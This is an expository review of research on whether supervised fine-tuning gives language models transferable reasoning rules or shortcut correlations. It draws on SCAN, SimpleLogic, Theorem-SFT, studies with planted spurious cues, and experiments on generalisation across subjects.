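# Does supervised fine-tuning teach language models abstract rules or surface correlations?

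## What fine-tuning, systematic generalisation and shortcuts are

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a language model on example answers so that it produces similar ones. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. They also use it to improve reasoning, by training the model on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, logic, science or code. A model trained this way usually does well on new problems of the same kind, but researchers disagree about what it has learned. It may have learned a rule of inference that works for any subject and any number of steps, or it may rely on features of the training problems that happened to accompany the right answers. The difference becomes visible only when the model is given problems unlike those it was trained on.

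### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Developers run the network on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model family that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and whose data and training steps they published in full. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training, which includes SFT, at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.

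Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but nothing in pretraining makes it stop there, and it goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

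SFT changes this with pairs of prompts and answers. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, …, *y*_T for the tokens of the example answer. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the negative log-likelihood of the answer tokens, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The formula is the one used in pretraining, except that the sum skips the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to respond to questions, not to predict them, and scoring the prompt tokens can lead it to memorise prompts.

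In this loss, the earlier tokens *y*₍<t₎ come from the example answer, not from the model, so during SFT the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The loss also has no term for how the model arrives at a token, so any dependence of output on input that makes the right tokens more probable will lower it, whether that dependence is a logical rule or an accidental correlation in the data set.

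### Chain of thought, in-context learning and reinforcement learning

An example answer can give only the final answer, or it can include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. Suppose the prompt is "All herons are waders. All waders are birds. Does it follow that all herons are birds?" Without a chain of thought, the example answer is "Yes", and the whole training signal comes from that one word. With a chain of thought, the answer might be "Every heron is a wader. Every wader is a bird. So whatever is a heron is also a bird. Yes." The loss then covers twenty words, most of which spell out the inference.

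Real chains are far longer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, including false starts and checks. To measure what the thinking part contributes, they also made a version of the data without it, leaving a short stepwise summary and the answer. Developers also train models both with and without reasoning traces. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned from the same base and data mix, one trained with reasoning traces and the other with them removed.

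A model can also pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked a model from the GPT-3 family to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The prompt held two solved examples, one with two words and one with three. When the examples gave only the answers, the model got every four-word list wrong. When they also gave the steps, it got 84.2% of four-word lists right but 31.8% of twelve-word lists.

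In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of copying example answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most current reasoning models go through both SFT and RL. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 had SFT on thinking traces, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL. Ettinger and colleagues had also deliberately mixed thinking traces into a late stage of base training. To find out what SFT taught such a model, researchers have to compare it with the model just before SFT and consider what that earlier model had already learned.

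### Systematic generalisation

The idea of systematicity comes from an older debate about the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might not be able to, because they could learn either sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic because thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be recombined, and that neural networks are not guaranteed to be systematic.

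They made the same point about inference. A mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer P from "P and Q", because both steps are the same operation. In a footnote, they allowed that a mind might manage an inference with short premises and fail at the same inference with long ones, which they thought would be neither surprising nor very interesting. This exception makes language models' failures on longer problems hard to interpret, because a model may lack the rule, or may have it and lose track while applying it.

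Systematic generalisation means correctly applying known rules and parts in combinations, lengths or contents that were absent from training. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, borrow an example from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, that whoever understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should understand "brown cat". The most popular way to make a problem new is to make it longer, but that isn't the only way. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained networks to find the moves that turn one grid of digits into another. Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles and 55.3% of puzzles built so that the moves interfere with one another. The gap remained among puzzles that didn't exceed the lengths seen in training.

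*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) brought the subject into modern machine learning with SCAN, a miniature language of commands that each have exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means a left turn followed by JUMP. SCAN has 20,910 commands built from thirteen words, and its outputs are built from six actions. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard design of the time, from scratch on part of the commands and tested them on the rest, dividing the commands in different ways.

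When the commands were split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network got 99.8% right. When the networks were trained on all commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 or more, the best score was 20.8%. In the most famous version, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, while they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%, because turning left is part of many other commands, such as "walk left". The networks had therefore seen that action in many contexts, but had seen the action JUMP in only one.

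Later work has solved most of SCAN. Zhou and colleagues reached 99.7% on the division by length without any training, using a prompt that showed the model how to break a long command into short ones. The same model scored 16.7% with an ordinary prompt, so the result shows that it could follow a decomposition people gave it, but is weaker evidence of whether it would find one itself. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) nearly eliminated the errors on "jump", but their network still failed every item in the division by length.

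### Abstraction and shortcut

"Rule" and "surface correlation" are loose terms, and looking inside a network seldom settles which one applies. It is more useful to define them by how a model's answers respond to edits of the problem. Some edits, such as changing names, rewording the text or reordering the premises, leave the correct answer the same. Others, such as replacing "all" with "some", alter only a few words but change the logic. A model has learned an abstract rule to the extent that its answers stay the same under the first kind of edit and change when the logic does. It has learned a shortcut to the extent that its answers follow a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Both kinds of edit are needed to tell the two apart, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would also give the same answers when names change.

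The inference about herons has the general form "all a are b, all b are c, so all a are c". A model that merely chains words, joining the outer terms whenever two premises share a middle term, would accept this inference correctly. It would also wrongly accept "some a are b, some b are c, so some a are c". Some pets are black and some black things are lumps of coal, yet no pet is a lump of coal, because the black things that are pets need not be the black things that are coal. When the second premise is "all b are c", the conclusion does follow, because that premise covers every b, including those that are a.

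| Premises | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? | Answer from chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All a are b; all b are c | All a are c | Yes | Yes |
| Some a are b; all b are c | Some a are c | Yes | Yes |
| All a are b; some b are c | Some a are c | No | Yes |
| Some a are b; some b are c | Some a are c | No | Yes |

A training set with all four forms would rule out chaining, but it would not force the model to learn the logic, because the conclusion in the table also follows exactly when the second premise begins with "all". A model that depends on that word gets all four rows right but goes wrong when someone states the premises in the opposite order. Removing one shortcut from the data may therefore leave another in place.

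### Why a high score does not settle the matter

Test problems are in-distribution when they come from the same process as the training problems, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. Most reported accuracy is measured on in-distribution problems, where a model that has learned a good shortcut scores the same as one that has learned the rule.

Suppose a training set contains only the first two rows of the table, plus some invalid problems made by breaking the chain ("all a are b, all d are c, so all a are c"). The set has both "yes" and "no" answers, but chaining gets every item right, as it will on a test set produced in the same way. If chaining and the rule give the training answers the same probabilities, they have the same loss, so nothing in the data would push the model from one to the other. Written reasoning does not necessarily help, since "whatever is an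 a is also a c" can be a template with two slots to fill. Only conflict items, problems on which the rule and the suspected cue give different answers, can distinguish them.

Two networks can have nearly equal in-distribution scores and generalise very differently. Lake and Baroni (2023) compared two networks of the same basic architecture on SCAN. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other by meta-learning, on many small tasks in which the words kept changing meaning, so that the network had to infer the meanings from examples in its input. The ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 0.00% on a random split of the commands and 99.27% on composed "jump" commands. The meta-learning network's error rates were 0.02% and 0.22%. Choosing by in-distribution score would have meant picking the network that failed on almost all the composed commands.

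Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rebuilt the better network, which Lake and Baroni had trained to infer small invented languages from 14 examples each. The rebuilt network answered 95.2% of new queries correctly. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms already seen in training, and only one included a form absent from training. Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the rule. It exceeded 99% where the main rule was a function word applied to the single word before it, but dropped to 74.0% where the function word stood between two phrases of any length. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures and has not abstracted the rules.

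The choice between abstract rules and shortcuts may be too stark for the evidence. Getting 74% of such sequences exactly right is far better than guessing but far worse than following a rule would achieve. The early SCAN networks showed a similar in-between state. When Lake and Baroni added 8 composed "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%. It was 77.8% with 16 commands and 88.4% with 32. A network that had discovered that "jump" behaves like "walk" should have gone straight to 100% at some point, and none did. Abstraction and shortcuts are better seen as the ends of a scale, and one model can be at different points on it for different problems. For example, it might handle "all" by the rule and "some" by chaining, and this difference wouldn't be visible in its average score.

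There are three main views of how SFT affects a model's place on that scale. The first is that SFT reinforces surface correlations, because a model can lower its loss by using any cue that predicts the answers in the training examples. The best-known slogan for this view is that SFT memorises while RL generalises. The second view, which Ren and colleagues defend, is that SFT does teach transferable rules if the training runs long enough, the data are good and the base model is strong. The third is that SFT mostly selects among abilities the model already gained in pretraining. This selection is called elicitation, and it would mean that whether the fine-tuned model follows a rule depends chiefly on whether the base model already could.

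## The view that fine-tuning reinforces surface correlations

Worked solutions contain regularities that have nothing to do with logic, such as stock phrases, typical numbers, or a theorem that usually follows a certain keyword. People who hold this view accept that fine-tuned models get many answers right, but they think fine-tuning makes models rely more on these regularities to produce those answers.

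### The argument from the loss

When a rule and a surface cue agree on every training example, both can reach the same low loss, so the outcome depends on which one the model learns first. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which aims to lower the current loss. A cue that is easy to compute from the input lowers the loss early. Once the cue predicts the answers almost perfectly, little loss remains to drive the model to learn the rule. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point in causal terms, arguing that weight updates cannot separate what made a task learnable from what merely correlated with it.

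In experiments, small networks have favored easy features over harder ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a four-layer network had to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned the easy output first, and the main directions of variation in its internal activity reflected only the easy feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that received a handwritten digit and a photograph together, either of which was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which models sometimes relied more on an easy feature than on a harder one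 that predicted the labels more accurately.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the argument into a formula. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate solution *p* has a total cost of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complicated rule becomes cheaper than a simple cue when

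$$N > \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}} - D_{\text{rule}}}$$

Suppose the rule is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue. A cue that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47 extra bits per example to correct its errors, so the rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 2,100 examples. If the cue is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. If the cue is always right, it needs no corrections, and the rule's description stays longer however many examples there are.

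Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with misleading colours, and the networks switched features as the data grew in the way the formula predicts. The argument is open to challenge because the description length *L* in the formula depends on the learner. A learner that already has the right concepts needs fewer bits to state the rule, and pretraining might supply those concepts.

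### Cues that come with the logic

In the best-known demonstration in logic, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model that is tiny by current standards, on a set of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts about a person, some rules and a query. For example, given the facts that Alice is smart and cautious and the rule that anyone smart and cautious is sad, the query "Alice is sad" is true. Any query that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and up to six steps of inference. They are written from fixed templates and require no knowledge of the world.

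BERT is large enough to solve every SimpleLogic problem, as Zhang and colleagues showed by working out a set of weights by hand that does so. Any failure after training would therefore mean that training had not found a solution that exists.

They then generated problems in two ways. In Rule-Priority sampling, they drew the facts and rules at random and computed which queries followed. In Label-Priority sampling, they first decided at random which adjectives were true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, and the correct rule of inference is the same for both. They trained one model on each sample, with these results on new problems:

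| Training sample | Test sample | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A model trained on both samples together did well on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly altered Label-Priority sampling so that true queries had more alternative proofs.

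They start from the fact that adding a rule to a problem can never undo a proof, because whatever followed before still follows. With the same adjectives and facts, a problem with more rules therefore has at least as many true conclusions, and a randomly chosen query is more likely to be true. In the Rule-Priority sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This correlation will appear in any sample, however carefully collected, that nobody has deliberately built to cancel it. But its shape varies with the sampling method, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes when the method changes.

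One can balance the data by discarding problems until "true" and "false" are equally common for every number of rules. The stronger the cue, the more problems must be discarded. If a share *p* of the problems with a given feature are true, and *p* is above one half, balancing keeps all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. That leaves a share of 2(1 − *p*), so one must generate 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many problems to keep the same number.

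Cues are harder to balance in combination. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, about 91% of the queries are true, so building a set with equal numbers of true and false queries means generating about 5.5 times as many problems as the set keeps. If the rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% of the queries are true and balancing takes 20 times as many problems. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6 times. There are countless such features, many too complicated for anyone to think of, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can balance them all.

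They did balance the number of rules in problems with up to 80 rules, by generating ten times as many problems. The model trained on the original sample scored 95.5% on six-step problems from that sample but 88.3% on balanced ones, which shows that it had been using the number of rules as a cue. A model trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, up from 57.3%, but most of the accuracy gap remained.

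The argument shows that any natural sample of logic problems contains useful cues, but not that every model must use them. Discarding problems is also not the only way to break a correlation. The conclusion that BERT had not learned to reason is too strong. After training on Rule-Priority problems, BERT got 99.3% of two-step Label-Priority problems right, which is hard to explain if it was just counting rules. It also had to answer in a single pass, without writing any steps.

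### Memorising the wrong thing

More recent work reports similar failures in much larger models. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on altered arithmetic in which it had to infer the changed rule. Training on eight alterations did not give it a skill that carried over to a ninth.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that memorisation is harmless in itself, but that ordinary SFT makes models memorise the wrong thing. A worked solution shows a theorem in use but seldom states when the theorem applies or which part of the figure plays which role. The model has to infer both from examples, and it is easier to learn to associate keywords with theorem names.

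They looked for two kinds of mistake. The first is applying a theorem without checking its conditions. When asked whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to triangles with various angles, models were more inclined to say yes if the question contained the words "right angle", even when the stated angle was not 90°. The second is applying a theorem's conclusion to the wrong object. A tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point where they meet, but models also gave 90° for other angles near a tangent, and ordinary SFT made this worse.

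Their remedy, Theorem-SFT, changes the training examples but not the training method. They extracted theorem names from the solutions in two training sets, MATH and GeoQA, and had a model write an entry for each theorem. Each entry contains a definition, the conditions, an explanation with every symbol defined, two worked examples and a counterexample that breaks a condition. The training data excludes the original problems. It has about 6,400 entries from MATH and 3,800 from GeoQA, plus more than 8,000 entries that chain two to five theorems together.

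The table gives accuracy before fine-tuning, after ordinary SFT on problems and solutions, and after Theorem-SFT on all layers. GeoQA contains geometry questions with diagrams, but the theorem entries are text only.

| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary SFT | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LiveBench | 35.6% | 45.4% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | MATH-500 | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
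| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | GeoQA | 36.0% | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GeoQA | 49.5% | 38.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GeoQA | 23.2% | 31.9% | 35.7% |

Across three text models and six tests, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy in 14 of 18 cases and Theorem-SFT raised it in 17. This is good evidence that the form of the examples matters, but weaker evidence that ordinary SFT generally damages reasoning, since ordinary SFT raised some scores considerably and beat Theorem-SFT on LiveBench for the smallest Llama model. The developers had also already fine-tuned all these models, so a drop may mean that the new examples were worse than the developers' own.

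It is also unclear whether the gains come from learning the conditions of theorems. On MATH-500, the small Llama model failed to check conditions 45.4 times per 100 answers before training, 48.0 times after ordinary SFT and 43.0 times after Theorem-SFT. These differences are small compared with the changes in accuracy. In Mistral, ordinary SFT reduced both kinds of error on the same test.

In one of the successes that Peng and colleagues print, the model had to solve (*x* − 3)³ + (*x* − 7)³ = (2*x* − 10)³. It expanded the right-hand side incorrectly, writing 400*x* for 600*x*. It then factored the wrong polynomial as if it were the correct one and got the true roots, 3, 5 and 7. The answer counts as correct, though the factoring does not follow from the line before it.

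Peng and colleagues say that both methods use the same underlying knowledge, because every theorem comes from the training solutions. But the model that wrote the entries received only each theorem's name, so the definitions, conditions and counterexamples came from that model and may have taught things that the solutions did not contain.

### Looking for shortcuts in the gradients

Shortcuts that are hard to see in the training data may be easier to detect in how the data change the model. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim that training examples which encourage shortcuts can be recognized by two features of their gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction and strength of the change the example would make to the model.

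To find the first signature, they compute the gradient *g*ₛ of a training example *s* and the average gradient *g*ᵥ of a separate validation set, chosen so that only real reasoning gives the right answers. They then take the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$A(s) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_V\rVert}$$

Learning from an example with *A* near 1 would also improve the validation answers. Learning from one with *A* near 0 would have no effect on them, and learning from one with a negative *A* would make them worse. A low *A* therefore counts as a sign of a shortcut.

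The second signature is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it. With ℓₜ as the loss on token *t*, it is

$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}{\sum_{t \in \text{answer or reasoning}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}$$

A high *R* means that the example mostly teaches the model what to answer and contributes little on how to get there.

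Cao and colleagues compute a score *S* by adding the amount by which *A* falls below 0.3 to the amount by which *R* exceeds 0.5, then weight each example by *e*^(−3*S*) in training. An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and keeps about 17% of its influence. They also edit the gradients of suspicious examples, removing the part that lies along the validation gradient and halving the part that comes from the answer. Removing the part along the validation gradient makes sense when *A* is negative, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part of the update that would have helped.

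In one task, the model had to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether *a* is at least 5. On conflict items, where the rule and the shortcut give different answers, accuracy was 3.2% with ordinary training and 95.8% with the new method. Average accuracy over three tasks rose from 19.4% to 87.9%.

These figures are weak evidence about large language models, however, because the network had 3.2 million weights, no pretraining, and 2,000 training examples per task. Cao and colleagues describe 70% of the training examples as following the shortcut rule and 30% as following the true one. If so, most training labels follow the shortcut wherever the two rules disagree, and a model that learned the shortcut was fitting its labels correctly. The argument from the loss concerns a harder case, in which the labels are right and the cue merely agrees with them. The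 method also needs validation examples on which the shortcut fails, so someone must already know which shortcut to look for.

### Varying the share of spurious examples

A direct way to test the view is to fine-tune pretrained models on data with a planted cue and vary how common the cue is. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a data company, did this with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. They planted nine cues, each in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

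They compared SFT with two methods that also learn from bad answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test problems, with the 10% condition before the arrow and the 90% condition after it. It leaves out two instruction-following patterns on which SFT scored zero in both conditions.

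| Pattern planted in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: result always from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Maths: solution contains a set word | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Documents: answer contains a set word | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Documents: answer contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
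| Documents: answer lies late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Documents: answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |

SFT's accuracy collapsed when 90% of the example answers were "no answer", and it clearly fell when the answers always appeared late in the passage. But in four of the seven rows, accuracy rose as the pattern became more common. If fine-tuning always reinforced any cue present, accuracy should have fallen in all seven.

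The training data explain some of this. The set words and dates distinguish good answers from bad ones, but SFT trains only on the good ones, so in SFT these patterns are a matter of style and cannot replace the reasoning. In the maths problems with small results, Shuieh and colleagues added a final division to the question. The example solutions still contained correct working, so a model could lower its loss on most tokens only by getting the arithmetic right.

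The study does not rank the methods cleanly. DPO and KTO already led SFT by more than 20 points in mathematics when the patterns were rare, so the patterns cannot explain that lead. SFT also used a higher learning rate and three passes over the data, while the other methods used one pass.

### Does a model learn every cue it could use?

The argument from the loss assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the rule. This is usually true for a network that starts from random weights, but a pretrained model has already learned a great deal. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether that makes a difference by fine-tuning versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sentences that fitted two explanations equally well. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and "the" somewhere before "a". They then tested the model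 on sentences that had either the grammatical feature or the surface feature, but not both.

The outcome depended on how much text the model was pretrained on. Versions with little pretraining could already represent the grammatical features, since they learned them when the training data left no alternative, but they followed the surface feature when both were available. The standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical feature fairly regularly even when the surface feature was also available. Versions with more pretraining also generally needed fewer corrective examples to switch to the grammatical feature.

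*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. *Think Twice* (2023) reports that question-answering models that were larger and had more pretraining generally relied less on biased features after fine-tuning, with some exceptions.

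A shortcut that is usually right can sometimes help a network learn the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to say whether the sum of a list of numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. None of the two-layer networks learned the true rule when the shortcut was right in half the training examples, and so carried no information, but 77% did when it was right in 90% of them. One-layer networks kept using the shortcut. The networks had no pretraining, so the result doesn't directly apply to SFT, but it shows that learning a shortcut early need not prevent a network from learning the rule later.

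None of this guarantees that a large model will prefer a logical rule. Internet text gives models constant practice in grammar and much less in six-step deduction, so pretraining may make it easier for them to recognize a verb in -ing than to recognize that a statement follows from a set of rules. The failure that *MatheMagic* reports, in a model pretrained on far more text than RoBERTa, is consistent with this.

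### What the remedies imply

If SFT itself were at fault, changing the training examples should not fix the problem. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024), a follow-up study on SimpleLogic, tests this by fine-tuning BART, a pretrained model of about BERT's size that can write text, on the same problems with proofs added. Training it to write whole proofs did not help. The model trained on Rule-Priority problems scored 84.5% on problems of that type and 75.2% on Label-Priority problems. It also transferred less well than a model trained on balanced data, which suggests that it was still counting rules.

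They then split the proofs into single steps. The model learned only to name the next rule to apply, while a simple program applied it and updated the list of facts. Accuracy was now above 99.8% for every combination of training and test sample. The problems were the same, but the number of rules in a problem hardly helps a model decide which rule applies next, so that cue had lost most of its value. This shows that SFT can teach a single step of inference reliably, but not whether the model could chain steps without the program.

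Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, weakened the cues without discarding problems. They made a near-copy of each problem with the opposite answer, for example by removing a rule that the proof needs and adding a useless one. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. In small networks trained from scratch, adding the near-copies raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems of the trained length by about 7 points when the training data also included written reasoning steps. Without those steps, it made no measurable difference for direct answers, which suggests that removing a shortcut does not by itself make the rule learnable.

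Changing the training method while keeping the flawed data does not reliably help. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a data set about what people believe, in which shortcuts lead to the right answers. A judge model rated the logical consistency of the written reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

These results favour the conditional view over the strict claim that SFT can teach only surface correlations. Theorem-SFT and the single-step proofs use the same kind of loss as ordinary SFT but produce very different behaviour. In each case, though, somebody who already knew the rule built the examples around it, by writing out the conditions of theorems, splitting proofs into valid steps or making near-copies with a known answer. Most reasoning data consist of problems and solutions that nobody has prepared in this way, and the argument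 from the loss is still a good reason to expect models trained on such data to learn shortcuts.

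## The view that fine-tuning teaches transferable rules under the right conditions

A shortcut learned from training examples helps a model only where the same cue appears. For example, learning from geometry solutions that a certain keyword goes with a certain theorem does not help with a chemistry question or a programming task. Better scores in subjects absent from the training data are therefore evidence that SFT teaches more than the quirks of its examples. Ren and colleagues found large gains in other subjects after training on mathematics alone, provided that training ran long enough, the example solutions were good and the base model was strong. They think the best-known studies in which SFT failed to generalise lacked at least one of these conditions.

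### Scores fall before they rise

The main experiment used base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These versions had no earlier fine-tuning for the new training to undo. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B, generated several solutions to each of the 20,480 mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers, and Ren and colleagues kept one correct solution per problem. They trained the base models on the whole set eight times, in 640 steps of 256 examples each.

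They then tested the models on mathematics and on subjects that the training data did not cover. AIME24 is a set of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench has 511 programming tasks, GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and IFEval measures how accurately a model follows instructions. These are the averages over three training runs of the model with 14 billion weights:

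| Training steps | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

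After 20 steps, a quarter of the first pass, accuracy on code had more than halved. After 80 steps, one full pass, the model was much better at mathematics, slightly better at code and science, and worse at following instructions. These results alone would suggest that SFT on mathematics teaches little besides mathematics. Results were worse still in a separate one-pass run with a lower learning rate, which scored 34.4% on code and 40.5% on following instructions.

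Many answers during the dip probably hit the length limit, since they averaged 23,300 tokens (last column) and the model could write at most 32,768. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the model at step 40 derives an equation it cannot solve, notes several times that it is stuck and never reaches an answer. At step 640 it solves the same problem in two ways, sees that the results disagree, and finds and corrects the mistake. The model had learned to write long answers before it learned to finish them, so the dip need not mean that it had lost any knowledge of code or science.

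The length and hesitation of a long chain of thought are easy to learn, so by the argument from the loss, a network should learn them first and then stall. The model did not stall here, probably because the loss covers every token of the solution. Knowing that "wait" is a common word does little to help predict the algebra that follows it.

Ren and colleagues propose response length as a rough sign of how far training has progressed, because answers shorten as accuracy recovers. They also counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in answers to the science questions. Between step 40 and the end of training, these phrases fell from 25.7 to 9.9 per thousand tokens in wrong answers and from 14.7 to 9.2 in right answers. The counts don't separate real corrections from empty phrases, but they show that the better model did not simply use such phrases more often.

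The pattern also appeared with other data and models. Training the same 14B model on 20,480 programming problems gave a similar dip and recovery, and raised its AIME24 score to 60.3%, almost as high as training on mathematics did. After training on mathematics, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on code. But its score on instructions did not recover, ending at 42.3%, down from 55.2%.

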